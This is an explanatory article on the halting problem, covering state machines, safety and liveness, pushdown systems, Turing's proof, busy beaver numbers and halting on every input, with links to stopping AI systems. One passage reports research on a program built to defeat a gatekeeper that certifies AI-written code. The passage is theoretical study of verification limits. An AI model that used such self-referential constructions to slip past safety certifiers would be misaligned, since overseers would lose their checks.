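# Why no program can check that every program stops, and what this means for supervisory stops

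## How is a program's stopping described with states?

The halting problem is the task of working out, from a computer program and its input, whether the program eventually finishes or runs forever. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program, although the answer is obvious for many, such as one that prints a line and ends or one that enters a loop with no exit. The result goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. It belongs to computability theory, the part of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. Engineers run into this limit when they want a guarantee that a machine will shut down, and it comes up in arguments about whether people could reliably halt a misbehaving AI system.

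Stating the result exactly requires describing what a program is doing at a given moment and what it will do next. States are the usual way to do this.

### A pump controller

Take a small controller that runs a water pump. It is always in one of four states. In IDLE the pump is off and a job is waiting. In RUN the pump is moving one batch of water. In ALARM the pump has paused because of a fault. In STOPPED the pump is off until a person resets it. At the end of each phase the controller reads one signal from a sensor, either *ok* or *fault*, and this table fixes what happens next:

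| Current state | Next state on *ok* | Next state on *fault* |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | RUN | STOPPED |
| RUN | STOPPED | ALARM |
| ALARM | RUN | STOPPED |
| STOPPED | STOPPED | STOPPED |

A *state* is one of the finitely many situations in the program's control table, such as RUN. An *input* is anything that arrives from outside, such as *fault*. A *transition* is one entry in the table, such as the move from RUN to ALARM on *fault*. The *termination condition* is the set of states in which the program counts as finished, here just STOPPED. A program *halts*, or stops, when it enters one of them.

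A *configuration* is a program's control state together with the contents of its memory, which determine what the program does next. This controller has no memory apart from its state, so "RUN" is a complete configuration. If the controller also kept a count of batches, "RUN with three batches to go" and "RUN with two batches to go" would be different configurations with the same control state.

### Looking for a cycle

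Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that the controller reaches STOPPED whatever the sensor reports. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many endless sequences of *ok* and *fault*. But the table is also a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition, and the graph settles it: the controller reaches STOPPED on every endless input sequence exactly when no reachable cycle avoids STOPPED. ("Reachable" means that some inputs lead there from IDLE.)

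One direction is quick to prove. If there is such a cycle, the controller never reaches STOPPED when it receives the inputs that lead to the cycle and then, over and over, the inputs that take it round the cycle. It can't have passed through STOPPED on the way to the cycle, because no arrow leads from STOPPED to another state.

For the other direction, suppose that some endless input sequence never brings the controller to STOPPED. There are only three other states, and after three inputs the controller has made four visits to them, counting the state where it started, so it has been in some state twice. The path between those two visits is a reachable cycle that avoids STOPPED. If there is no such cycle, the controller must therefore reach STOPPED within three inputs. By the same count, a machine with *n* unfinished states and no reachable cycle among them must finish within *n* inputs.

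People who build model checkers (tools that test a system's state graph against a requirement) call a path that runs into a loop a lasso. Their standard device is the Büchi automaton, a finite state machine that reads endless inputs and accepts one if the run passes through a marked state infinitely often. According to TU Munich's *Checking emptiness of Büchi automata*, such a machine accepts some input exactly when it has an accepting lasso, meaning a reachable loop that contains a marked state. If IDLE, RUN and ALARM are the marked states, this becomes the question about the pump. RWTH Aachen's *Verifying ω-regular properties* describes a similar method for checking that a condition eventually holds for good, which is to search for a reachable cycle containing a state where the condition fails.

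The pump table contains a bad cycle. RUN goes to ALARM on *fault*, and ALARM goes back to RUN on *ok*. The sequence *ok, fault, ok, fault* and so on keeps the controller switching between the two states forever. A loose float switch that trips when the pump vibrates and settles when the pump pauses would produce this sequence. No single entry in the table looks wrong, and resuming after a fault has cleared is sensible by itself.

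In a table this small a person can spot the cycle. For larger ones there is depth-first search:

1. Begin at the starting state and mark it "in progress".
2. Follow the arrows out of the current state one at a time, ignoring those into STOPPED. If an arrow leads to an unmarked state, mark that state "in progress" and carry on from there. If it leads to a state already in progress, report a cycle.
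3. When a state has no arrows left to follow, mark it "finished" and go back to the state before it. Arrows into finished states need no action.

On the pump, the search goes from IDLE to RUN to ALARM, then finds the arrow from ALARM back to RUN, which is still in progress. It handles each state once and each arrow once, so the running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. The pump has three unfinished states and six transitions out of them. The TU Munich material has in mind automata with tens of millions of states, whose graphs the program builds as it searches. (The memory of an ordinary computer has vastly more configurations than that, so finiteness alone is less help than it sounds.)

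The simplest repair changes one entry so that ALARM goes to STOPPED on *ok* as well. The longest route is then IDLE, RUN, ALARM, STOPPED, which takes three inputs. The repaired controller is a *total* program, one that halts on every input, but a harmless glitch now ends the job. Another repair allows one resumption by adding a fifth state, RETRY, which the controller enters from ALARM on *ok* and leaves for STOPPED on either signal. Allowing ten resumptions would take more extra states, each standing for a different count.

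The graph search makes the question "does this controller always reach STOPPED?" *decidable* for every controller with a finite table. A question is decidable when some algorithm that always halts answers it correctly, yes or no, in every case. Any yes-or-no question about one fixed program is trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Decidability is therefore only interesting for questions about an infinite family of programs.

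### Safety and liveness

"The pump eventually stops" is a different sort of requirement from "the pump never restarts straight after an alarm". Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the difference precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states. If a program halts, they repeat its final state forever, as in the bottom row of the pump table. A property is then the set of sequences that satisfy the requirement.

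A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run breaks the property, some finite beginning of that run already breaks it, and so does every continuation of that beginning. For example, "RUN never comes directly after ALARM" is a safety property. The original controller can break it with the run IDLE, RUN, ALARM, RUN, whatever states follow.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "The controller eventually reaches STOPPED" is a liveness property. Even if the pump's controller has moved between RUN and ALARM a million times, the next signal might still move it to STOPPED, so no finite log can show that the property has been violated.

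Adding a deadline changes the property's classification. "The controller reaches STOPPED within three inputs" is a safety property, because once a log shows three inputs without STOPPED, nothing later can undo the breach. It is also stricter than the version without a deadline. The repaired pump meets both.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The pump stays out of ALARM until it stops" means that the pump must not enter ALARM before STOPPED (safety) and must eventually reach STOPPED (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is total correctness, which requires that a program halt (liveness) and that it not halt with a wrong answer (safety).

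### One counter, or one stack

Instead of adding copies of the RUN and ALARM states for every possible count, a designer could give the controller a counter, which is a register that can hold any whole number, zero or larger, with no upper limit. The program can add one to the counter, check whether it is zero, and subtract one if it isn't.

The counter holds the number of batches left to pump after the current one. On *ok* in RUN, the controller now moves to STOPPED only if the count is zero. Otherwise it subtracts one and stays in RUN. A fault spoils the batch, so the controller adds one when it returns from ALARM to RUN on *ok*. The rest of the original table is unchanged.

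A configuration is now a pair such as (RUN, 2), and there are infinitely many of them. The earlier argument relied on running out of new configurations, so it no longer applies, and a cycle search fails whether it looks for repeated control states or repeated configurations. If the count starts at 2 and the sensor always reports *ok*, the run is (IDLE, 2), (RUN, 2), (RUN, 1), (RUN, 0), (STOPPED, 0). The control state RUN occurs three times in a row, yet the controller stops, so a repeated control state does not show that a run is endless. If the count starts at 0 and the signals alternate between *ok* and *fault*, the run is (IDLE, 0), (RUN, 0), (ALARM, 0), (RUN, 1), (ALARM, 1), (RUN, 2) and so on. This run never ends, but no configuration in it repeats, so a search for repeated configurations would follow it forever without finding one.

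The obvious fallback is to run the program and watch. That works in one direction only. If a program halts on a given input, running it will eventually show as much, but if it doesn't, the observer waits forever and never learns whether to wait longer. A property is *confirmable* when some procedure eventually confirms it whenever it holds and never confirms it otherwise. "This program halts on this input" is confirmable. (Textbooks say "recursively enumerable" or "semi-decidable".)

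With a single counter, however, stopping remains decidable by a cleverer method. The same method works for a stack, which is a pile of symbols where the program can read, add or remove only the top one. A counter is a stack with one kind of symbol, where the height of the pile is the number. A finite table plus a stack is called a pushdown system. Pushdown systems matter to computer scientists because programming languages use a stack to keep track of procedures that call one another. *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) surveys the method.

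It rests on one observation. Until the program removes the top symbol, nothing it does can depend on what lies underneath. For the pump, this means that whatever happens between a count of 5 and the first moment the count drops to 4 could equally well happen between 905 and 904. So it is enough to know, for each pair of control states, whether the controller can start in one and end in the other with the count lower by one. With four control states there are at most sixteen such facts, and three rules generate all the true ones:

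- A transition may subtract one directly. RUN does so on *ok*, which gives the fact "RUN to RUN".
- A transition may leave the count alone and lead to a state that already has a fact. IDLE leads to RUN on *ok*, which gives "IDLE to RUN".
- A transition may add one, after which the program has to come down twice. ALARM adds one and leads to RUN, and two uses of "RUN to RUN" give "ALARM to RUN".

Applying the rules again adds nothing new, so the complete list has three facts. In general, the number of rounds is at most the number of states squared, times the number of stack symbols. According to Carayol and Hague, the mathematician J. Richard Büchi first proved that a finite automaton can describe the infinite set of reachable configurations, using a procedure that took exponential time, and Didier Caucal later found one that takes polynomial time.

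A modified pigeonhole argument also applies here. An endless run has infinitely many moments after which the count never falls any lower. There are only finitely many control states, so two of these moments share a control state, and they can be chosen so that the count is zero at both or at neither. The program can then repeat the stretch between them forever. A check for endless runs can therefore look for a return to the same control state during which the count never falls below its starting value. RUN to ALARM to RUN is such a return, and it ends with the count one higher than it started. Carayol and Hague also report that Bouajjani and colleagues combined several of these analyses to check requirements in the alternation-free μ-calculus, a logic that can express "every run reaches STOPPED".

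### Two counters, or a tape

A single stack is manageable because the program can reach a buried symbol only by discarding everything on top of it. With a second stack, the program can instead move those symbols across, read what was underneath, and move them back, so two stacks joined at the top work as a tape.

A *Turing machine* has a finite control table, a tape and a head. The tape is an endless row of squares, each holding one symbol, and the head scans one square at a time. Each rule takes the current state and the scanned symbol and determines what the machine writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. An example of a rule is "In state RUN, scanning 0: write 1, move right, go to ALARM." The whole input is on the tape at the start and nothing arrives later, so a machine and an input together have exactly one run. The pump's signals keep coming, so the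 question about it had to cover every endless sequence of signals.

The configuration of a Turing machine consists of its state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Turing called this the "complete configuration" in his 1936 paper, where "configuration" alone means only the state and the scanned symbol. His machines were meant to print the digits of a number forever, not to halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* traces the halting convention to the logician Emil Post, whose version of the machine stops when it reaches a state with no action to perform.

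Minsky (1961) proved in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* that two counters can replace a tape, by encoding the tape and the head's position as a single number. The 0s and 1s on the tape form a binary number *k*, with the end square as the units digit, and *x* is the number of the square under the head, counting from zero. The first counter holds 2^k × 3^(2^x). For a blank tape with the head on square 0, the counter holds 3. Moving the head to square 1 doubles the exponent of 3, which gives 9. Writing a 1 there adds 2 to *k*, which gives 4 × 9 = 36.

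The program carries out each step of the Turing machine by multiplying and dividing by small primes, using the second counter for intermediate results. To multiply by five, it repeatedly takes one from the first counter and adds five to the second until the first is empty, then moves the total back. To read a square, it subtracts 2^x from *k* as many times as it can. If the number of subtractions is odd, the square holds a 1. All this needs only two kinds of instruction, "add one, then go to a given line" and "subtract one if the counter isn't zero, then go to one of two lines depending on whether it was zero". The machine is impractical, because a tape with 1s on its first ten squares already needs a number of more than 300 digits. But it can compute anything a Turing machine can, provided that the input *n* is entered as 2^n and the answer is read in the same form.

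An algorithm can therefore always decide which configurations a program reaches if the program has one counter, but not if it has two. With one stack or one counter, a finite automaton describes all the configurations that the program can reach. With two counters, *Most Properties are Undecidable for Transitive Tense Logics* (2026) relies on a theorem that, for one particular machine and starting configuration, no algorithm can decide which configurations the machine reaches.

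### One machine for all programs

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. He wrote a machine's rules as a string of letters and then turned the letters into digits, so that each machine became a whole number. His four-state machine for printing 010101… becomes a 47-digit number. The *universal machine* starts with a machine's description on its tape and works out that machine's configurations one after another. This means that one program can take another as input and run it step by step, which matters for the undecidability proofs.

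The Church–Turing thesis, named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, justifies drawing conclusions about all software from a device with a paper tape. In the common version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning roughly anything a person could work out by following fixed rules. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "effective" is an informal idea, but most computer scientists accept it. The unlimited tape makes negative results stronger, because if a machine with endless memory and time can't solve a problem, no computer that anyone builds will solve it.

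Minsky's construction is also an example of a *reduction*, a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. It turns "does this Turing machine halt on this input?" into "does this two-counter program halt from this starting number?" An algorithm for the counter question would therefore also answer the Turing machine question, so if no algorithm can answer the Turing machine question, none can answer the counter question. Researchers like to translate from two-counter machines because they are so simple. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) uses them for a question about arithmetic, and the 2026 paper on tense logics uses them for questions about reasoning over time.

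A reduction can prove a problem undecidable only if another problem is already known to be undecidable, so someone had to prove the first case directly. Church, Post and Turing each did so in their own formalism. Turing's first case was whether a given machine will keep printing digits forever.

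## Why can no program decide whether every program stops?

Textbooks today usually begin with halting instead of endless printing, because the direct proof then takes only a few lines. Suppose someone has written a *decider* for halting, a program D that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and answers "halts" if p halts on x and "runs forever" if it doesn't. The proof puts D inside another program, Q, and finds an input on which D must be wrong.

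### The program that does the opposite

Q takes one input, the text of a program p:

```
program Q(p):
    if D(p, p) = "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        halt
```

The call D(p, p) determines whether p halts when its input is its own text. Such an input is ordinary: a program that counts the lines in a file can count the lines in its own source file. Q then does the opposite of what D predicted for p.

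Now run Q on its own text. It starts by computing D(Q, Q), and because D always finishes, there are two cases:

- D answers "halts". Q then enters the endless loop, so it doesn't halt on its own text, and D was wrong.
- D answers "runs forever". Q then halts at once, and D was wrong again.

So D can't exist. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give this as one of the most common modern versions of the argument. The argument assumes nothing about how D works, so it covers even methods that nobody has thought of yet. It also produces a specific counterexample. If someone offers a program as a halting decider, anyone can paste it into the text of Q and run the proposed decider on that pair, and any answer it gives will be wrong.

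### The diagonal table

A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, as P1, P2, P3 and so on. Now draw a table with a row for each program and a column for each program text used as input. The entries below are invented, and "runs" is short for "runs forever":

| Program | Input P1 | Input P2 | Input P3 | Input P4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
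| P1 | **halts** | runs | halts | halts | … |
| P2 | runs | **runs** | runs | runs | … |
| P3 | halts | halts | **halts** | runs | … |
| P4 | halts | runs | runs | **runs** | … |
| Opposite of the diagonal | runs | halts | runs | halts | … |

The bottom row differs from P1's row in the first column, from P2's row in the second, and so on down the list. Since the list contains every program, the bottom row is not the row of any program. The mathematician Georg Cantor used the same method in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence made from two symbols.

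The table itself is consistent. Every entry is a fact about one program and one input, and the bottom row is a definite sequence of such entries, but no program behaves as that row describes. The contradiction arises only if a decider exists, because a programmer could then use it to write a program that does, Q.

### What happens without each premise

The proof requires all four of its premises: D always answers, D is always right, D is itself a program, and programs can take other programs as input.

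The contradiction arises only if D is guaranteed to answer. Suppose instead that D runs p on x and answers "halts" if the run ends. This D never gives a wrong answer. Given Q and Q's own text, D simulates Q. Q starts by running D on the same pair, which simulates Q again, and this repeats without end. Q runs forever and D never answers, so there is no contradiction.

If D may sometimes be wrong, it is easy to write. For example, a decider that answers "halts" every time is correct about every program that halts. But any decider that always gives an answer must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If D were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect decider, which can't exist.

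Letting the decider toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a randomised decider gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 for every program and input. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that it could be converted into an ordinary decider. The standard conversion simulates the randomised decider on every possible sequence of tosses, trying longer and longer sequences, and adds up the probability of the sequences that lead to each answer. For instance, a run that answers "halts" after three tosses adds 1/8 to the total for "halts". The total for the right answer eventually passes 1/2, while the total for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3, so the conversion returns whichever answer passes 1/2 first. This is extremely slow, but it always finishes and is always right, so it would be the D that can't exist. The same method works for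 any success rate above 1/2, so every randomised decider must do no better than a fair coin on at least one program and input.

Q can contain D because D is itself a program. Logicians also study machines that can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary source of correct answers that no program computes. A machine with an oracle for halting can decide whether each ordinary program halts. But it can't decide this for machines that have the same oracle, which Pérez-Acle proves by repeating the argument about Q for these machines.

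The computer scientist Eric Hehner raises a different objection in *the Halting Problem*. Hehner thinks the inconsistency arises only when D and the programs it judges share a language, so a program in a second language might be able to decide which programs in the first one stop. The usual reply is that general-purpose languages can all simulate one another. A programmer could translate D into the first language, or give Q an interpreter for the second, and the proof would still work. To avoid this, the second language would have to compute something that no Turing machine can, which would make the Church–Turing thesis false.

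Finite controllers like the pump's can't in general take one another's tables as input and analyse them. The depth-first search that found the pump's bad cycle is a decider for these controllers, but it isn't a finite controller itself, because it needs more memory for larger tables. A Q built from it would therefore be a general program, which the search isn't designed to check. The proof doesn't rule out the method for one-counter programs either, for the same reason.

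### Programs that use their own text

Q gets its own text from whoever runs it. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can also produce its own text and use it, a result known as the recursion theorem. For any program T(t, x) that takes a program text t and an input x, there is a program E that does, on every x, exactly what T does when t is the text of E. To build E, let fill(s) be the text of the two-input program s with its first input fixed to s itself. Let B be the two-input program "given s and x, compute fill(s), then run T on fill(s) and x", and let E be fill(B). Running E on x means running B with s equal to B, so B computes fill(B), which is the text of E, and runs T on that text and x. A programmer may therefore begin any program with the line "let t be the text of this program".

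A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid mistakes, but it must leave some programs undecided. Suppose C always answers "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know", and its first two answers are never wrong. By the recursion theorem, there is a program R that runs C on R's own text, loops forever if C answers "halts", and halts otherwise. C can't answer "halts", because R would then loop forever, or "runs forever", because R would then halt. So C answers "don't know", and R halts. Anyone who is sure that C makes no mistakes can work out that R halts, but C can't. Adding R to C as a special case gives a new checker, and the same construction produces another program for which the new checker must answer "don't know".

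Pérez-Acle applies this trick to a gatekeeper that must approve programs written by an AI assistant before they run. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and is therefore safe. Its text is longer than the gatekeeper's verifier by only a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle also built such programs for four real certifiers, and none certified the program designed for it. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, random programs rarely cause this problem. Tools that may answer "don't know" are still useful on much real software.

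### Halting is confirmable, running forever is not

If a program halts on an input, running it will eventually confirm this. No procedure can confirm that a program runs forever whenever it does and never when it doesn't. If such a procedure existed, we could alternate steps between it and running the program. Exactly one of the two would eventually produce an answer, because the program either halts or runs forever. Together they would decide whether any program halts, which no program can do.

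People can prove that particular programs run forever, but no error-free procedure identifies all such programs. Each procedure misses infinitely many, because if it missed only a finite number, a programmer could add those cases by hand and make it complete.

Mathematical proof has the same limit. Given a set of axioms, a computer can generate every possible proof one by one, stopping if it finds a proof that a given program runs forever. If the axioms never falsely prove that a program runs forever, this search is an error-free procedure for confirming that programs run forever, and like any such procedure, it must miss some. So for any such set of axioms, some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove it.

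### Turing, Church and the name

*On Computable Numbers*, the 1936 paper, contains very little of this modern presentation. It calls a machine *circular* if it only ever prints a finite number of digits, and *circle-free* otherwise. A circle-free machine works as Turing intended.

Turing's proof supposes that some machine can tell the two kinds apart. Another machine, H, uses it to go through all machine descriptions in order and skip the circular ones. H prints the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on along the diagonal. There is always another circle-free machine to come, so H should print digits forever. But H eventually reaches its own description. If it is the fortieth circle-free machine on the list, it must compute its own fortieth digit. To do that, it simulates itself up to the same point, where the simulated H must compute the fortieth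 digit too. H never prints that digit, so it is circular. Unlike Q, which reverses the diagonal, H copies it.

Turing derived from this that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. He then used that result to answer the *Entscheidungsproblem* of the paper's title. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method that decides whether a formula of logic is provable, and Turing showed that none exists.

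Church had published the same answer a few weeks before Turing's paper reached the London Mathematical Society in May 1936. Church worked with the lambda calculus, in which computing means rewriting an expression until no rule applies, and proved that no algorithm can tell which expressions ever reach that point. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, observes that finishing was therefore part of Church's idea of a computation but not of Turing's.

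The printing problem and the halting problem are equally hard. For example, we can turn a question about printing into one about halting by altering the machine to halt when it would have printed a 0 and loop if it would have stopped for any other reason. Deciding whether a machine is circle-free is strictly harder than either problem, and even an oracle for halting wouldn't be enough. It is similar in difficulty to checking whether a program halts on all inputs.

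Kleene stated the halting problem in a 1952 textbook and proved it unsolvable with a self-referential argument. The American logician Martin Davis used the name in print in 1958 and thought he had probably already used it in lectures in 1952. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because his 1936 paper introduced the machines, the numbering of programs and the universal machine. Many programmers first learned of the result in 1965, when Christopher Strachey published a very short proof in *The Computer Journal*. According to a post by egdaylight, several readers wrote in to disagree.

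### No waiting time is long enough

No computable rule can give, for every program, a waiting time after which a program that is still running will never stop. If there were such a rule, we could decide whether any program stops by running it for that long, and no program can decide this in every case. An engineer therefore can't calculate a time limit from a program's size and reliably conclude that anything still running after that limit will never stop.

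The *busy beaver* numbers, introduced by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962, measure how long the wait would have to be. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine that has n states and two tape symbols, starts on a blank tape, and eventually stops. It is a definite finite number because there are only finitely many machines with n states. The definition also covers programs that need an input, since extra states can write the input onto the blank tape first.

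Anyone who had S(n), or any larger number, could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. Since no program can decide halting for all machines, no computable function can stay above S. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) write in *At the Limits of Computability* that the busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable sequence, including towers of exponentials.

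| States | Longest run that halts, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine in the table in 1989. Only in 2024 did an online collaboration, whose members mostly had no academic post, prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are more than 16 trillion five-state tables, but the proof fills in each entry only when the machine's run needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine.

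Each machine then goes through a series of deciders, each of which can settle only some family of machines. Most look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed their own proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for a person watching it to see a pattern in any feasible time. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the whole argument.

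The six-state bound comes from a machine that a contributor with the username mxdys found in June 2025, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. In the table's notation, 10↑↑3 is a tower of three 10s, 10^(10^10), and fractional heights fill in the values between whole towers. The machine halts, but its running time is a tower of 10s whose height is a second tower of 10s, whose height is a third tower about eight 10s high. As of 30 October 2026, nobody had shown whether another 608 six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, halt or run forever.

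Nobody knows whether a machine called Antihydra ever halts. Dos Santos and colleagues describe its behaviour exactly with two whole numbers, a and b, which are the lengths of two blocks of 1s on the tape. After 11 steps, a = 0 and b = 4. From then on, if b is even, the machine adds 2 to a and changes b to 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd and a is above 0, it subtracts 1 from a and changes b to (3b + 3)/2. If b is odd and a is 0, it halts. The pairs begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). If odd and even values of b come up about equally often, a keeps growing and the machine almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved it.

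Some machines encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 25 states that tests even numbers and halts if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Deciding whether it halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is false. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so that machine never halts.

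A third machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that ZF can't prove this.

AI systems can help people settle more cases, but a learned decider is still a program, so the proof applies to it unchanged. Q can contain a copy of its weights. Retraining the decider on the Q it failed on produces a different program, which will fail on another Q built the same way.

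Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system around the Gemini model that simulates unresolved machines, searches for patterns on the tape, proposes rules that summarise many steps at once, and proves those rules in the proof assistant Lean. For eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis, it found and proved exact arithmetic rules of the same general kind as Antihydra's. Each machine halts if and only if its rules lead to a halting configuration, and whether they do is still unknown for all eleven.

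## Why is stopping on every input harder to check than stopping on one?

The halting problem concerns one program and one input. An engineer who needs a program to shut down reliably usually wants more than that, because the program will meet inputs that nobody has tried, and a fault may leave it in a condition that no input would have produced. A countdown shows the difference:

```
program Countdown(n):
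    while n is not 0:
        subtract 1 from n
    halt
```

This program halts after five subtractions on input 5, and it halts on every other whole number from zero up. But if a memory fault changes n to −1 during the run, and nothing limits how far below zero n can go, the program subtracts forever without reaching 0. If the test is changed to "while n is above 0", the program halts from every configuration.

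We can require a program to halt on a given input, on every input, or from every configuration in which a fault might leave it. Each requirement is stricter than the one before, but for Turing machines the second is the hardest to check.

### "For all" followed by "there is"

A program p halts on every input if the following statement is true:

*For all n there is a t such that p(n) has halted by step t.*

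For any particular n and t, checking the last part is easy: run p on n for t steps and look. The difficulty comes from the two quantifiers in front, "for all" and "there is". The time t may depend on n, so each input can have its own waiting time, and there are infinitely many inputs. (With only finitely many, one could run them all side by side and wait for the last to halt.)

Logicians classify statements by their pattern of quantifiers, in what they call the arithmetical hierarchy. Hamlen, in *Enforceability Theory*, a set of lecture slides on computer security, illustrates its lower levels with claims about halting much like these:

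| Claim | With the quantifiers written out | Level |
|---|---|---|
| p halts on input 5 | There is a t such that p(5) has halted by step t | Σ⁰₁ |
| p runs forever on input 5 | For all t, p(5) is still running at step t | Π⁰₁ |
| p runs forever on some input | There is an n such that for all t, p(n) is still running at step t | Σ⁰₂ |
| p halts on every input | For all n there is a t such that p(n) has halted by step t | Π⁰₂ |

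The letter Π means the statement begins with "for all", and Σ means it begins with "there is". The lower number counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers, and the raised 0 means the quantifiers range over numbers rather than sets of numbers. The confirmable properties are exactly those at level Σ⁰₁, because a procedure can try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until one works.

Pérez-Acle describes halting on every input as a duty to eventually answer every customer. A finite log covers only finitely many customers, so it can't show that the program will answer the rest. It can't show a breach either, because the duty is a liveness property, which sets no deadline, and a customer still waiting when the log ends could be answered later.

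This is suggestive but not yet a proof, because a property with a complicated definition may also have an equivalent, simpler one that makes it easy to check. Pérez-Acle uses two reductions to rule that out.

### The two reductions

No procedure can confirm every case in which a machine M runs forever on an input w, as the proof about halting deciders showed. Both reductions turn the question of whether M runs forever on w into a question about a program's behaviour on all inputs.

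The first program runs M for a limited time and misbehaves if M has stopped by then:

```
program A(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has halted by then:
        loop forever
    else:
        halt
```

If M never halts on w, then A halts on every input n, because M is still running after n steps. If M halts at step s, then A halts on inputs below s and loops on s and above. So A halts on every input exactly when M runs forever on w. A procedure that could confirm that a program halts on every input could therefore confirm that M runs forever on w, which no procedure can do in general.

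A also shows how little testing can establish here. If M halts at step one million, A passes tests on inputs 0 to 999,999 and fails on every later one.

The second program ignores its input:

```
program B(n):
    run M on w until it halts
    halt
```

B halts on every input if M halts on w, and on no input if M runs forever on w. So a procedure that could confirm that a program runs forever on some input could also confirm that M runs forever on w, which is again impossible in general.

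If a program stops on a given input, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. But no general procedure is guaranteed to confirm that a program stops on every input when it does, or that it fails to stop on some input when it doesn't, even with unlimited time.

Any error-free checker must therefore miss infinitely many programs that halt on every input and infinitely many that don't. Pérez-Acle's self-referential trick, which defeated the safety gatekeeper, produces examples of both. For instance, a program can ignore its input, search for a certificate that it sometimes fails to halt, and halt if it finds one. An error-free checker can't issue that certificate, because the program would then halt on every input, so the search never ends.

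With an oracle for halting, a procedure could detect any program p that fails to halt on some input. It would ask the oracle whether p halts on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and report a failure at the first "no". But if p halts on every input, every answer is "yes" and the procedure never finishes. Pérez-Acle shows that deciding whether a program halts on every input takes a stronger oracle, one that also answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle.

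Halting on every input is also *complete* for level Π⁰₂, meaning that every other question at that level reduces to it. To reduce a question of the form "for all n, is there an m that passes a certain test?", one writes a program that takes n and tries each m in turn until one passes. For the question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, the program takes n, searches for such a pair above n, and halts when it finds one. It halts on every input exactly when there are infinitely many such pairs.

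### The Collatz loop

A program doesn't have to contain a hidden machine to raise this difficulty. The following one fits on a few lines:

```
program Collatz(n):
    while n is above 1:
        if n is even: replace n by n/2
        else: replace n by 3n + 1
    halt
```

Reaching 1 from 6 takes 8 steps (6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). Reaching it from 7 takes 16 (7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). Neighbouring inputs can behave very differently. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and from 28 takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111, and the values climb as high as 9,232.

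The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz probably posed in the 1930s, is that this program halts on every positive whole number. It was still unresolved in November 2026, when Vasilyev (2026) asked in *Up or down at every integer* how much the rule would have to change to make its behaviour provable.

The Collatz conjecture could fail in two ways. Some starting number might lead into a loop that doesn't contain 1, and anyone who ran the program from that number would eventually see a value repeat. Or the values might grow without end, and then no finite stretch of the run would prove it. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, would be a single even number that a computer could check in finite time. Pérez-Acle mentions the two conjectures together as examples of the same kind, but the Collatz conjecture in its plain form has the "for all, there is" pattern, while Goldbach's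 needs only "for all".

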